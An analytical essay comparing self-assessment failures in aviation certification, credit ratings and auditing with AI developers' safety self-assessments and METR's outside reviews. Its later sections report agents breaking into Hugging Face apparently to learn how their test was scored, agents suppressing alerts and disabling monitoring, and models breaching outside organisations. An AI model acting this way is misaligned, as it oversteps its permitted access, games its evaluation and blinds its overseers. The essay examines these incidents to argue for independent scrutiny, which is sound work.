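By November 2016, the FAA had delegated 79 of the 737 MAX's 91 certification plans to Boeing, according to a 2020 timeline of the certification by the US transport department's inspector general. The Joint Authorities Technical Review, an international panel of aviation regulators, reported in 2019 that about 45 FAA staff oversaw some 1,500 people in Boeing's approval unit.

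The FAA certified the aircraft in March 2017. Its new software, MCAS, could push the nose down without a command from the pilots, based on readings from a single sensor. In October 2018, a faulty sensor triggered MCAS more than 20 times on a Lion Air flight, and the plane crashed into the Java Sea. The same kind of failure brought down an Ethiopian Airlines flight in March 2019. The two crashes killed 346 people.

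In 2016, during development, Boeing changed the MCAS software so that it could move the tail surface that controls the aircraft's pitch roughly four times as far. The inspector general found that the FAA's flight-test staff knew of the change, but that key certification engineers and the officials who set pilot training did not. The FAA let Boeing leave MCAS out of the pilots' manual. In a 2021 settlement with the Justice Department, Boeing admitted that two of its technical pilots had deceived the FAA about the system, although a jury later acquitted the only one prosecutors charged.

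After an 18-month investigation, Democratic staff of the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure published *The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020). They found that one of the Boeing employees who represented the FAA knew the company was delivering aircraft with a sensor warning that didn't work, and did not tell the FAA. In a 2016 internal Boeing survey, 39% of the representatives who responded reported undue pressure. JURIST's *House committee finds failings at Boeing and FAA in 737 MAX probe* (2020) lists this kind of conflict of interest among the report's five main factors, alongside production pressure, faulty assumptions and concealment.

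The FAA had the legal power to take back any of the delegated work, but its managers were sometimes reluctant to confront Boeing. Airline Weekly's *737 MAX Accidents 'Horrific Culmination' of Boeing, FAA Missteps, House Says* quotes the investigators' finding that FAA managers overrode their own technical experts and sided with Boeing on design issues. The committee called this regulatory capture. A regulator that deferred to Boeing might have approved the aircraft even if its own staff had done all the work, so delegation alone doesn't explain the failure.

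Boeing and the FAA suggested afterwards that the certification had complied with the regulations. The committee replied that two crashes of a compliant aircraft proved that the regulatory system was broken. Under Anthropic's June proposals, a developer could likewise truthfully certify that it had followed its own framework and still release a dangerous model.

Congress responded in December 2020 with the Aircraft Certification, Safety, and Accountability Act. The act still lets manufacturers' employees act for the FAA, but the FAA must approve each of them, and managers may not interfere with their work. Manufacturers must now tell the FAA about any system that can move the flight controls without the pilot's command. The FAA must also check a manufacturer's assumptions about how pilots will react before it delegates approval of a critical design feature.

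An expert panel that the Act set up reported in 2024 that Boeing had reorganised its approval unit in ways that made retaliation harder, but that managers could still punish employees through their pay or their ranking for layoffs.

### Credit ratings paid for by borrowers

A credit rating is an agency's opinion on how likely a borrower is to repay a debt. Agencies used to sell their ratings to investors. In 1970, Moody's began charging the companies that issued the bonds, and Standard & Poor's (S&P) did the same in 1974. For about four years, the two agencies rated many of the same bonds while issuers paid Moody's and investors paid S&P.

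*Does It Matter Who Pays for Bond Ratings?* (Jiang, Stanford and Xie, 2012) compared S&P's and Moody's ratings of the same bonds before and after S&P began charging issuers. While Moody's charged issuers and S&P still charged investors, S&P's ratings were lower. Once S&P also charged issuers, its ratings rose to match Moody's. The increase appeared only on bonds that promised larger fees or had weaker credit, where S&P had more to gain from pleasing the issuer.

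A higher rating can be correct, since an agency that works for the issuer may learn reassuring facts it would otherwise miss, but it is hard to see why those facts would turn up mainly where the fees were larger. Duflo and colleagues cite a similar result from 2011, when Strobl and Xia compared an agency paid by issuers with one paid by investors. The gap between the two agencies' ratings widened when the issuer-paid agency plausibly had more business at stake.

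Ratings can also be too generous even when every agency is honest, because an issuer can ask several for a preliminary view and publish the best one. Suppose each of three honest agencies has a 20% chance of wrongly passing a bad bond, and their errors are independent. An issuer that consults all three has a 49% chance of finding at least one that will pass it. This is the "evaluator shopping" that Anthropic worries about.

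The most expensive failure involved mortgage securities, which are bundles of home loans that banks sell to investors. The US Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission reported in 2011 that the rating agency Moody's eventually downgraded 83% of the mortgage securities it had given its top rating in 2006. The fees that banks paid the agencies were only part of the cause. The agencies' models also badly underestimated the chance that house prices would fall across the whole country, and an agency paid by investors could have made the same mistake.

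The reforms mostly did not change the payment arrangement. In 2008 the rating agencies agreed with New York's attorney general to charge upfront, so they had less to gain from offering a generous rating to win the final fee. The Dodd-Frank Act of 2010 required the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) to study a system that would assign agencies to some securities, much as Gujarat later assigned auditors. The SEC published its study in 2012 but did not create the system.

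### Enron and Arthur Andersen

Enron, an American energy company, collapsed in December 2001 after admitting that it had overstated its profits for years. Its auditor, Arthur Andersen, was one of the five largest accounting firms in the world. In 2000, Enron paid Andersen $25 million for auditing its accounts and $27 million for other services. Some of those other services concerned the partnerships that Enron used to hide its debts. A committee of Enron's board found in the Powers report (2002) that Andersen had charged $5.7 million for advice on two groups of deals involving these partnerships.

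Carl Bass, a partner in the Andersen group that ruled on difficult accounting questions, objected to some of Enron's methods. Enron complained about him, and in March 2001 Andersen took him off Enron matters.

The Andersen case is evidence against relying on reputation to keep an assessor honest. Enron's fees came to less than 1% of Andersen's worldwide revenue of about $9.3 billion, too little to justify risking the whole firm. But Enron mattered far more to the Houston partners who ran the audit, because their careers depended on keeping the client. After a court convicted Andersen of obstructing justice by destroying documents, the firm stopped auditing public companies. The Supreme Court overturned the conviction in 2005, too late to save the firm.

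The Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002 barred auditors from selling most other services to the companies they audit, required a new lead partner on each audit every five years, and let independent directors choose the auditor instead of executives. It also created the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB), a non-profit corporation under the SEC that registers auditors, inspects their work and can fine them. Three former SEC chairmen also wanted companies to change audit firms periodically, according to Duflo and colleagues, but Congress did not require it.

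The audited company still pays the auditor, and in 2023 PCAOB staff reported serious deficiencies in 46% of the audits they inspected. The board picks riskier audits to inspect, so the figure for all audits is probably lower. Inspections can also be undermined if auditors learn which files will be checked, because they can tidy those and neglect the rest. KPMG, another large accounting firm, hired staff from the board and obtained its confidential lists of upcoming inspections. In 2019 it paid $50 million to settle SEC charges over this and other misconduct.

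Researchers have borrowed from these reforms for AI. *Outsider Oversight* (2022), a paper on third-party AI audits, draws on the PCAOB's experience to propose a board that would oversee auditors and set the scope of their work. It also favours letting a regulator choose the auditors or pay them from a central fund, which goes further than Sarbanes-Oxley and is closer to the Gujarat trial. Brundage and colleagues propose public registers of auditors' conflicts of interest and a waiting period before staff can move between an auditor and a company it audits.

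### Where firms' own checks have worked

Boeing and Enron are famous because they failed, so they are weak evidence of how often self-judgement goes wrong. The Gujarat trial avoids this problem by including every eligible plant in its two regions, but it covers only one industry in one state.

Delegated certification has a long record besides the 737 MAX. US passenger airlines had no crash that killed more than a handful of people between February 2009 and January 2025, even though manufacturers' own employees had approved much of the design work on the aircraft they flew. Pilots, mechanics and air traffic controllers deserve much of the credit, but this record would be hard to explain if delegation were generally disastrous.

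Aviation accidents are public, and an agency that neither builds nor certifies aircraft investigates them. A manufacturer that approves a bad design can therefore expect others to trace the fault to it, usually within a few years.

Some companies also police themselves fairly well. The US Environmental Protection Agency reduces penalties for companies that find, report and correct their own violations. *Coming Clean and Cleaning Up* (Toffel and Short, 2011) found that companies that did so later improved their compliance and environmental performance. These companies chose to take part, so they may have been unusually conscientious. They also knew the agency could inspect them anyway and would punish violations they had hidden.

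Certification can also work when the client pays for it. ISO 14001 is an international standard for how a company manages its effect on the environment, and companies normally hire their own certifiers. Potoski and Prakash (2005), in *Covenants with Weak Swords*, studied more than 3,000 American facilities and found that the certified ones reduced their pollution more than the others, even after allowing for each facility's earlier record. American regulators could inspect all of these facilities, so the study doesn't show what certification would achieve where nobody else was checking.

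Financial auditing provides a more direct test of outside inspection. Some governments used to stop the PCAOB from inspecting local auditors whose clients sold shares in the United States. *Does PCAOB Inspection Access Improve Audit Quality?* (Lamoreaux, 2016) compared these auditors with foreign auditors the board could inspect. Those open to inspection more often warned that a client might fail or had weak financial controls. Clients paid the auditors in both groups, so the prospect of inspection seems to improve audits even when clients still pay for them.

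Reputation also helps a little. Even in Gujarat's old system, Duflo and colleagues found some evidence that auditors known for accuracy could charge more. They expect reputation to work better in markets with only a few large auditors, such as the American market in which Andersen was one of five. But they note that recent American experience shows reputation isn't enough without regulatory oversight.

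### How far the comparison holds

Pollution is much easier to check than AI risk. In Gujarat, a second team could measure at the same outlet within a couple of weeks, using the same equipment, and expect a similar reading. A large difference was good evidence that the auditor had done the job badly or made up the reading.

Two honest AI evaluators could reach results as far apart as METR's two estimates for GPT-5.4, which came from the same test data, so a gap of that size would not prove that either was biased. Paying AI evaluators for matching a re-check, as the Gujarat trial paid its auditors, would also be risky. The safest way to earn the bonus would be to copy the re-checker's methods, and the evaluators would then miss the same problems the re-checker does.

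Some parts of an AI assessment are closer to a pollution reading. An auditor can check whether a developer ran every test it promised, reported all the results and kept its security controls switched on. Random assignment and surprise re-checks could probably work for these questions now, though a developer could pass and still have an unsafe model.

Credit ratings are a closer comparison for the harder questions in AI evaluation, because they are also predictions about rare events. Rating agencies had decades of data on defaults and still misjudged mortgage securities, which were fairly new. AI evaluators have no record of past catastrophes to test their predictions against. Removing the conflict of interest would make their judgements more honest, but they would still lack that data.

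Assessors are also scarcer in AI. Gujarat had 42 audit firms in the first year of the trial, and any of them could do the work. Brundage and colleagues warn that frontier AI has a small pool of technical experts. Excluding everyone with ties to a developer might leave too few auditors, but admitting them without safeguards would bring back the conflicts of interest. Brundage and colleagues suggest allowing exceptions that the auditor must justify and disclose prominently. A new auditor would also need time to understand a developer's systems, and Duflo and colleagues suggest assigning auditors for longer than a year when the work is complex.

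Gujarat also had legal limits on pollution and a regulator that could cut off a plant's electricity. The owners of the dirtiest plants cut their pollution because they feared the regulator, while those whose plants were only slightly over the limit had less to fear and hardly changed. AI developers mostly set their own limits, so even if an honest auditor told the public that a model was dangerous, that might not give anyone the power to stop its release.

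## How have AI developers' own assessments compared with outside ones?

Outsiders can rarely re-check an AI company's results the way the engineering colleges re-checked Gujarat's factories, because they would need its unreleased models and internal records. The best example so far of such a check is METR's study of Anthropic, published on 5 November 2026. It examined how much AI is speeding up the development of better AI, a question Anthropic had already answered for itself.

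The pace of AI progress affects safety because faster progress leaves less time to find the dangers in each new model. Sam McCandlish, the Anthropic co-founder responsible for its scaling policy, made the same point in his response to the study. He added that outsiders struggle to measure the pace because most of the research happens inside the companies.

### How much faster is Anthropic moving?

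In February 2026, Anthropic published a risk report with a section on automated research. METR (2026) reviewed that section in May and did not think it adequately supported its conclusion. Anthropic had relied partly on a survey about how people used its model, and METR objected to the sample size, the framing and the coarseness of the questions. METR also thought Anthropic had overlooked the possibility that AI could greatly speed up research before it could do it entirely by itself. According to METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*, Anthropic's argument depended substantially on non-public evidence, so an ordinary reader could not have checked it.

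In July, the METR researcher Thomas Kwa estimated the speed-up from public figures. Anthropic had reported that its contributors were merging eight times as much code per day as in 2021–2024. Assuming that the new code was as good and as concise as the old, Kwa (2026) inferred that coding agents alone had more than doubled a researcher's effective output. He said that others at METR disagreed, and that Anthropic's Claude had checked the mathematics but no other person had.

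METR then examined Anthropic's internal data from 12 August to 29 October, including the scores of unreleased models, and held about 15 interviews. Its main conclusion, quoted by the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, was that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. METR would not be surprised if the true figure were closer to 1.3 or 3 times.

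The figures in circulation measure several different things.

| What it measures | Whose figure | Increase |
|---|---|---|
| Code merged per day, compared with 2021–2024 | Anthropic | 8 times |
| Employees' productivity, by their own estimate | Anthropic staff, in informal polls | About 12 times |
| Growth in benchmark scores, from the Claude Haiku 5.5 system card | Anthropic | 1.7 times |
| Growth in benchmark scores, with newer unreleased models added | METR | 1.9 times |
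| Overall pace of improvement on well-specified tasks | METR | About 2 times |

A twelvefold gain for individuals and a twofold gain for the company could both be real. If AI made 55% of the work twelve times faster and the rest no faster, a year's work would take about six months. But Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports that METR considered the polls very weak evidence, partly because staff had put little effort into their answers.

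Only Anthropic's 1.7 and METR's 1.9 in the table can be compared directly. Both come from Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines scores from many tests into one scale. METR's figure is higher because it includes newer models that Anthropic had not released. Its 95% confidence interval runs from 1.5 to 2.8, which includes Anthropic's 1.7. According to thezvi, the system card for Claude Opus 5.5, published in September, had put the speed-up at 1.5 times or more, and METR's estimate doesn't contradict that.

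Anthropic and METR therefore broadly agreed, but METR used Anthropic's index and scores. If the index overstates progress, both figures are probably too high. METR's work is a better check on which models Anthropic counted than on whether the index measures the right thing.

The benchmark figures also don't show how much of the speed-up came from AI. METR was confident that faster growth in computing power was not the cause, and it guessed that AI accounted for about 80% of the acceleration. If that is right, AI alone raised the pace to about 1.8 times the old rate. Chan and Huamani report in *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* that METR was very uncertain about that share and that its staff disagreed about the evidence.

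METR was more critical of the risk report Anthropic had published in August. After reading the public and private versions, it said the public one "overall understates the level of acceleration that was occurring", as quoted in KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*. Timing might explain part of the gap. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* lists three recent unreleased models in METR's study, and only one had definitely finished training before August. However, METR's criticism was about acceleration already under way at the time.

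Before outsiders had access to the data, though, their estimates were less accurate than Anthropic's, despite their having less reason to shade the answer. METR's team had not expected a substantial acceleration, thezvi writes, and the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt had predicted a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times this year. Anthropic's September minimum of 1.5 times was closer to what METR eventually found.

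It is also hard to say which answer Anthropic would have preferred. The company was about to sell shares, and investors might like to hear that its research was moving twice as fast. But a high figure could trigger its own safety commitments. Ajeya Cotra of METR thought that Anthropic had already crossed the "dramatic acceleration" threshold in its scaling policy. McCandlish said that the company would publish its own analysis of where it stood against the policy.

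### What readers could not check

METR gave Anthropic a full report of about 100 pages. Under their agreement, Anthropic could remove any non-public information before publication, and it removed most of the evidence METR found most informative. METR could publish its overall conclusions, disclose that Anthropic had redacted material, and state which findings depended on it.

Readers can therefore see METR's conclusions but often not its reasoning. This matters most for its forecast. METR found no evidence of a major bottleneck, such as a shortage of data or computing power, that would stop further progress in the next 12 months. But it said that it was not confident in this result and that its understanding had changed several times as it received more detailed information. Anthropic redacted the analysis, so outside experts cannot check it for a bottleneck that METR missed.

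"We redacted a lot," McCandlish wrote in a statement carried by ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), and he agreed that this made METR's work harder to check. He said the details were commercially sensitive and could show other developers how to go faster, which would increase the danger. Both reasons are plausible, but they apply to the same pages, so readers can't tell how much Anthropic removed to protect the public and how much to protect itself.

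An outside reviewer can partly solve this problem by reading the full text and judging the redactions. METR did this in March for Anthropic's report on the risk that Claude Opus 4.6 might sabotage its users' work. METR's *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026) covers both the company's argument and its redactions, and METR found the evidence generally clear. In November, METR's own report contained redactions, and METR acknowledged that the public had to rely on its judgement more than was ideal.

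Relying on METR is still better than relying on Anthropic, because METR has less to gain from either answer. It runs on donations and does not accept compensation for its risk assessments. But AI companies give it free access to their models, and it could not do much of this work without their co-operation. Since October, Anthropic has also given a separate METR team employee-level access with a broader right to publish, according to CNA's *Anthropic grants AI evaluator METR employee-level access to its models*.

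### Who established the facts at Hugging Face?

When OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in July, Hugging Face was the first to disclose the break-in, on 16 July. OpenAI's technical report says the company identified its own agents as the likely culprits on 20 July. OpenAI announced this the next day.

On 26 August, OpenAI published its technical report and METR published a separate investigation. METR found that about 700 of some 1,200 agents had joined the attack, and judged that they had mainly been trying to understand how their test was scored. An outside judgement was useful here because OpenAI had an obvious interest in how people explained its agents' behaviour.

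Hugging Face could tell that someone had broken in, but OpenAI held the records of the agents' instructions and reasoning. Any outside account of the agents' motives depends on those records. An outside investigator can compare a company's story with the files it supplies, but can't easily tell whether the files are complete. Air crash investigators have less of this problem because the law lets them take the flight recorders.

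The intrusion also had an outside victim, Hugging Face, which would have known about it and could have kept looking for its source even if OpenAI had stayed silent. Outsiders can't investigate in this way when a model deceives its developer's own staff or switches off an internal alarm.

### How other incidents came to light

The 2026 record on disclosure is mixed. Google acknowledged Gemini's break-ins only after a press inquiry, and OpenAI was apparently slow to tell Australia about the medical data. According to the Anadolu Agency, Anthropic disclosed on 30 July that its models had breached three organisations during misconfigured tests dating back to April.

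Anthropic's disclosure came nine days after OpenAI's announcement about Hugging Face, which may have prompted Anthropic to look. If so, OpenAI's embarrassment led Anthropic to find its own failures. That is useful, but the public can't count on it happening.

Disclosing an incident also lets the developer explain it. The policy advocate Nathan Calvin complained that Anthropic had told Congress in a letter that its hacking incidents were "best understood as a consequence of the misconfiguration, rather than evidence of misaligned goals". The company later walked the letter back, according to Calvin's list of criticisms as given in thezvi's *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*. A misconfigured test environment and a model with misaligned goals need different fixes, and the first is much less damaging to the developer.

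These are only the incidents that became public. We don't know how many others there were, so we can't calculate what share the companies disclosed. A company with few reported incidents may have safer models, or it may have looked less carefully.

### California's lawsuit

California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI on 16 November, alleging that it knowingly developed and tested dangerous models without adequate safeguards and misled the public about safety. His office called the Hugging Face attack "entirely foreseeable" (Los Angeles Times, *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public*, 2026). The filing accuses OpenAI of breaking state law through deficient safety procedures and misleading statements (AFP, *California sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack, says it endangered the public*, 2026).

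OpenAI spokesman Drew Pusateri replied that the suit seemed to single out the company over a challenge every major AI lab had identified. He said in AP's *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026) that OpenAI had published detailed technical and independent reports and strengthened its safeguards since the incident. No court has ruled on any of the claims.

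Some of the state's evidence came from OpenAI itself. Bonta called the attack "only one of 80 known incidents". According to the complaint, OpenAI told his office that it had lost control of agents more than 80 times during testing. IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures* points out that these were the company's own reports, not 80 confirmed cyberattacks. Bonta also cites OpenAI's disclosure in October that agents inside the company had been able to suppress alerts and disable monitoring.

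Pusateri's reply is a fair warning against using the suit to rank companies, because a developer that monitored its agents closely would have more failures to report than one that didn't. But the reply doesn't address whether OpenAI's safeguards were adequate.

The suit could make developers more careful, but it could also make them less candid, since their lawyers can see how the state used OpenAI's disclosures. Reduced penalties for self-reporting, like those the US Environmental Protection Agency offers, might help. A legal duty to report incidents might also help, because keeping quiet would then be a legal risk.

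The state wants a court to order changes to OpenAI's practices and make it give up profits from any unlawful conduct. It also asks for penalties of $2,500 per violation from each defendant. If each of the 80 incidents counted as one violation, the total would be $200,000 per defendant, a trivial sum for OpenAI. The court could count violations differently, but the orders on practices and profits probably matter more. The case may also reveal new facts, because a court can compel a company to hand over evidence and its staff to testify under oath.

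### The case for letting developers assess themselves

Developers can measure things about their models that nobody else can. OpenAI's *Research acceleration*, updated in November, reports how often agents completed real research tasks inside the company. Between March and October, the estimated success rate rose from 23% to 46% on tasks that would take a person two to four hours, and from 13% to 35% on tasks of four to eight hours. The agents succeeded 79% of the time at monitoring training runs, but 35% of the time at launching them.

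Developers' internal figures help to correct an outside measurement. METR had estimated that Claude Opus 4.6, released in February, could complete about half of the software tasks that take a person 12 hours. By October, OpenAI's agents still failed more than half of the company's two-to-four-hour research tasks. The models and tasks differed, so the results don't strictly conflict. But Naam, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, uses internal data from OpenAI and Google to argue that benchmarks like METR's greatly overstate what AI can do in real research, where the work is messier. Naam could not have made that comparison without the companies' data.

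Developers also employ people with relevant expertise. METR reported that the two Anthropic employees it worked with most closely were probably the company's best-informed researchers on this kind of measurement. They collected data, did analysis and commented on METR's work. An outside team that refused such help might have been more independent but would probably have understood less.

Outside testers would also struggle to match the developers' computing power. At list prices, the median OpenAI researcher used $2,400 worth of AI a day in October, and a researcher at the 90th percentile used $23,000. Twenty working days at the higher rate would cost $460,000 per researcher. A charity that wanted to test models as intensively as the developers use them would have to raise large sums or accept free access from the companies it was examining.

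Developers have also volunteered bad news. According to thezvi's *Anthropic Risk Report*, the company's August risk report contained much new information that it did not have to disclose, some of it rather alarming. OpenAI called the Hugging Face attack a "warning shot" and says that AI companies should have to track and report how much AI is speeding up their research. OpenAI also reports that in 2025 it and Anthropic ran their own safety tests on each other's public models and published the results.

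This is a strong reason to require developers to measure and report, work that no outside body could take over soon, but a weaker reason to let them make the final judgment. Anthropic's August report was unusually open, but METR still concluded that it understated the acceleration. Even thezvi's praise was conditional on the company not silently leaving out the worst.

### Why weak measurement limits every assessor

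Even an honest assessor with full access could fail to answer the question, because the science of testing AI is immature. METR's best-known measurement is an example. METR times people on a set of software tasks, records how often a model succeeds at each one, and fits a curve of the model's success rate against the time the tasks take people. The model's "time horizon" is the task length at which the curve crosses 50%.

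To find that point, METR needs tasks that the model usually fails as well as tasks it usually completes. Claude Opus 4.6 solved some of the hardest tasks in the set, so few remained that could show the limit of its abilities. METR estimated 12 hours, but Lee (2026) notes in *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* that the confidence interval ran from 5 to 66 hours. That interval includes the score of the previous leader, GPT-5.2, which was about half as high. David Rein of METR said the group really meant it when it called the measurement "extremely noisy".

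This uncertainty carries over to claims that developers base on outside results. In June, Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* stated that Opus 4.6 "managed 12-hour tasks" and suggested that, if the trend held, AI could in 2027 do tasks that take a person weeks.

Harder tasks would narrow the range, but they wouldn't make the test more realistic. In *Against the METR graph*, Witkin objects that METR's tasks leave out much of what makes real work difficult. A computer can score every answer, the model never has to deal with other agents, and mistakes seldom have lasting consequences. METR acknowledges these differences. Witkin also argues that the human completion times come from a small and biased sample, in which case the scale may be inaccurate.

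Asking people how much AI helps them is not a reliable alternative. In a trial that METR published in 2025, experienced programmers believed that AI tools had made them about 20% faster, but the tools had made their work take 19% longer. AI tools have improved a lot since then, and many of Anthropic's staff are probably much faster with them, but the trial is still a good reason to doubt a figure like twelvefold that comes only from a poll.

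METR's estimate for Anthropic also depends on the baseline. It compares recent progress with an earlier period when, METR warns, progress may have been unusually slow. If the normal rate was 25% higher than the one METR used, the same recent scores would give a speed-up of about 1.5 instead of 1.9. Changing the evaluator or the source of funding would not settle which baseline is right.

Suppose a safety policy required stronger protections once progress had doubled. METR's best guess would be at the threshold, and its plausible range would extend well above and below it, so METR could not certify which side Anthropic was on. Anthropic could honestly argue for a factor of 1.3 and a critic for 3. The policy could avoid this dispute by requiring action whenever the upper end of the range passed the threshold. That would cause more false alarms, but the developer could no longer choose the end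 of the range that suited it.

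## Why can a developer not settle a dispute with a rival?

When an honest estimate covers a wide range, two rival companies can each pick the figure that suits them, and neither is a good judge of the other's choice. Courts address this problem with an old rule that nobody may judge a case in which they have a stake. In *Dimes v Grand Junction Canal* (1852), the House of Lords applied the rule to Lord Cottenham, one of the most senior judges in England, who had ruled in favour of a canal company while owning several thousand pounds' worth of its shares. The Lords set aside his ruling, although nobody believed that the shares had influenced him. They then considered the dispute themselves and also found for the company.

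Cottenham seems to have been right, but the losing side had no good reason to take his word for it. A developer that judges a competitor is in Cottenham's position. Amodei writes that customers and the media sometimes respond to a company's responsible practices, as recruits do. If so, news that one developer is careless brings its competitors business, staff and good publicity, whether or not the news is true.

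The earlier example of 1,000 models, 300 of them unsafe, also applies to accusations. Suppose a competitor would call all 300 unsafe models unsafe, along with 80% of the 700 safe ones. It would make 860 accusations, 300 of them correct, so an accusation should raise an outsider's estimate that the model is unsafe from 30% to about 35%. Now suppose the model's developer replies that it is safe, and that this developer, as before, would say so of every safe model and 80% of unsafe ones. If neither statement depends on the other, the outsider's estimate returns to exactly 30%.

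Rivals can still be very useful as accusers, because they have the expertise to find faults in each other's models and a strong motive to look. Milgrom and Roberts (1986), in *Relying on the Information of Interested Parties*, showed that people with opposed interests can lead even an unsophisticated decision-maker to the right answer, because each side brings up facts that the other would leave out. But their result assumes that nobody can lie about the evidence, so someone other than the rivals has to be able to check it.

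### Promises that depend on competitors

Some disputes are about whether a rival's conduct releases a developer from its own promises. Under its Preparedness Framework, OpenAI may lower the safeguards it requires if it can "rigorously confirm" that another developer has built or released a system with High or Critical capability without comparable protection. OpenAI must also judge that the change would not meaningfully increase the overall risk, and publicly acknowledge the change. It must keep its own safeguards more protective than the other developer's and share information to support that claim.

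OpenAI's *Updating our Preparedness Framework*, which announced the clause in April 2025, describes a rival that "releases" a high-risk system. The clause itself also covers a rival that only develops one, which is much harder for a competitor to confirm. Fortune (2025) reported that the clause drew criticism at the time.

The conditions are fairly strict and would probably prevent most abuse if somebody other than OpenAI applied them. But OpenAI's own advisory group and leadership decide whether the conditions are met, and they judge rivals' safeguards by whatever public evidence exists. A company with good safeguards that publishes little about them could look careless.

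The advisory group also considers the "baseline risk from other deployments" whenever it decides whether OpenAI's safeguards are sufficient. A rival's supposed carelessness could therefore count in favour of an ordinary release, apparently without the public admission the clause requires. OpenAI was revising the framework in August 2026, so the wording may change.

Anthropic's promises work the other way round. A rival's failings can loosen OpenAI's requirements, while a rival's good conduct can tighten Anthropic's. In the July 2026 version of its Responsible Scaling Policy, Anthropic makes three commitments that depend on competitors:

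- If it has clear evidence that no competitor will soon match its "highly capable" model, it will delay its work until it can make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained, or until it no longer believes it has a significant lead.
- If it has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model, or about to have one, can make that argument, it will match or exceed their protection and delay its work until it does.
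- If a competitor adopts a significantly better safety measure that Anthropic could copy at similar or lower cost, it will make a significant effort to match it, but won't necessarily delay anything.

The two companies' clauses have opposite effects when nobody knows what a rival is doing. On paper, OpenAI must keep its safeguards unless it can confirm that the rival lacks them. Anthropic's promises apply only if it has strong evidence about its competitors, so a lack of evidence leaves it free to continue. Its promises are especially easy to escape because they require this evidence about every relevant competitor, and one secretive company would be enough to release Anthropic from them. If there were five competitors, and Anthropic had an independent 80% chance of getting strong evidence about each, its chance of getting it about all five would be only 33%.

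Anthropic admits it will often lack the information to apply these commitments and will have to use its best judgement. It also says it would strongly consider pausing in other circumstances, so the commitments are a minimum.

Anthropic ties the term "highly capable" to its threshold for automated research. Ajeya Cotra of METR thinks Anthropic has already crossed that threshold. If she is right, whether Anthropic has to delay its work now depends partly on its own estimate of how advanced its competitors' unreleased models are.

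Anthropic makes a serious argument for clauses like these: if one careful developer paused while others carried on, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace. Thomas (2026), in *AI Companies Can’t Regulate Themselves. They Should Regulate Each Other*, quotes the company's explanation that unilateral commitments made little sense "if competitors are blazing ahead". GovAI thought it better for a company to be honest about its constraints than to retain commitments it wouldn't follow, but worried that other developers would use Anthropic's change as an excuse to weaken their own commitments.

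Anthropic's argument that pausing alone is dangerous depends on facts about its competitors. The argument may be right, but Anthropic decides for itself whether those facts are true, and it would benefit if they were. Anthropic comes close to accepting this problem in its policy, which says that its recommendations for the whole industry would probably work best if third parties decided which developers' safety arguments were adequate.

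### Accusations of copying

Distillation means training one AI model on the answers of another. Developers often do this with their own models to make cheaper versions, but Anthropic and other leading companies forbid competitors from doing it with theirs. In *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (February 2026), Anthropic accused three Chinese developers of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to send Claude more than 16 million requests. It attributed over 13 million of these to MiniMax, 3.4 million to Moonshot and 150,000, less than 1% of the total, to DeepSeek, by far the best known of the three.

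In June, Anthropic made a similar accusation against Alibaba in a letter to two US senators. Anthropic counted 28.8 million exchanges through almost 25,000 accounts in about six weeks, according to Music Business Worldwide's *Anthropic, fighting lawsuits over alleged copying of song lyrics, accuses Alibaba*.

Anthropic said it had traced the February accounts through internet addresses, technical records of the requests and, in some cases, reports from other companies that had seen the same behaviour. It also said that MiniMax redirected nearly half of its traffic to a new Anthropic model within 24 hours of the model's release. These claims are quite detailed, and the logs could well show who was asking the questions.

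However, Anthropic's logs can't show what happened to the answers its models gave. An investigator would need a Chinese company's training records to find out whether it trained its model on those answers, and how much the model improved as a result. Anthropic went well beyond what its logs could establish when it claimed that the Chinese developers' rapid advances "depend in significant part on capabilities extracted from American models".

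Anthropic had a lot to gain from being believed. The accusation made its competitors' progress look less impressive. It also strengthened the case for export controls on advanced chips, which the company had long favoured and which hold back those competitors. In the June letter, Anthropic asked Congress to close loopholes in those controls, penalise the Chinese developers and make it easier for American ones to share information about threats.

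Liu (2026), in *Are China's 'AI tigers' cheating?*, reported that OpenAI had made comparable allegations about DeepSeek in a memo to a congressional committee earlier in February. Reports of the same suspicious traffic from two companies are better evidence than a report from one, but both companies compete with DeepSeek and so have similar interests in accusing it.

The Chinese replies mostly avoided the specific allegations. In *China dismisses US AI distillation claims, vows countermeasures*, a September article in the state-run *Global Times*, Chen and Li (2026) reported that China's commerce ministry had called the claims groundless and described distillation as a common practice that American companies also use. Anthropic had already said that distillation was widespread and often legitimate. Its complaint was about fraudulent accounts and broken terms of service, which the ministry's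 point doesn't address. In *Anthropic's 'distillation' claims against Chinese firm lack substance*, Chen and Zhang (2026) quoted a Chinese expert as saying Anthropic was trying to "kick away the ladder". Alibaba had not responded to the newspaper's questions.

The ministry also accused the Americans of a double standard, a charge with more merit. Music publishers are suing Anthropic for training Claude on song lyrics without a licence, with one claim for over $3 billion. Anthropic argues that this was fair use, a legal exception to copyright. But even if Anthropic lost every one of those cases, that would not show whether Alibaba had used fake accounts.

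Each government then sided with its own country's company. According to The News International's *Why China is rejecting US claims that Moonshot AI stole Anthropic technology* (2026), the Trump administration accused Moonshot in July of illegally using Anthropic's technology, and China rejected the claim. The American statement is useful evidence if officials had their own intelligence about Moonshot's training, but it adds very little if they relied on Anthropic's logs, because it would repeat any mistakes in them.

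### When OpenAI and Anthropic tested each other

Developers also compare the safety of their models, and in 2025 OpenAI and Anthropic tried to do this more fairly than usual by testing each other's models. In June and early July, OpenAI tested Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4, and Anthropic tested GPT-4o, GPT-4.1, o3 and o4-mini. Each company relaxed some outer safeguards so that the other could test the model itself. They published their findings on the same day in August.

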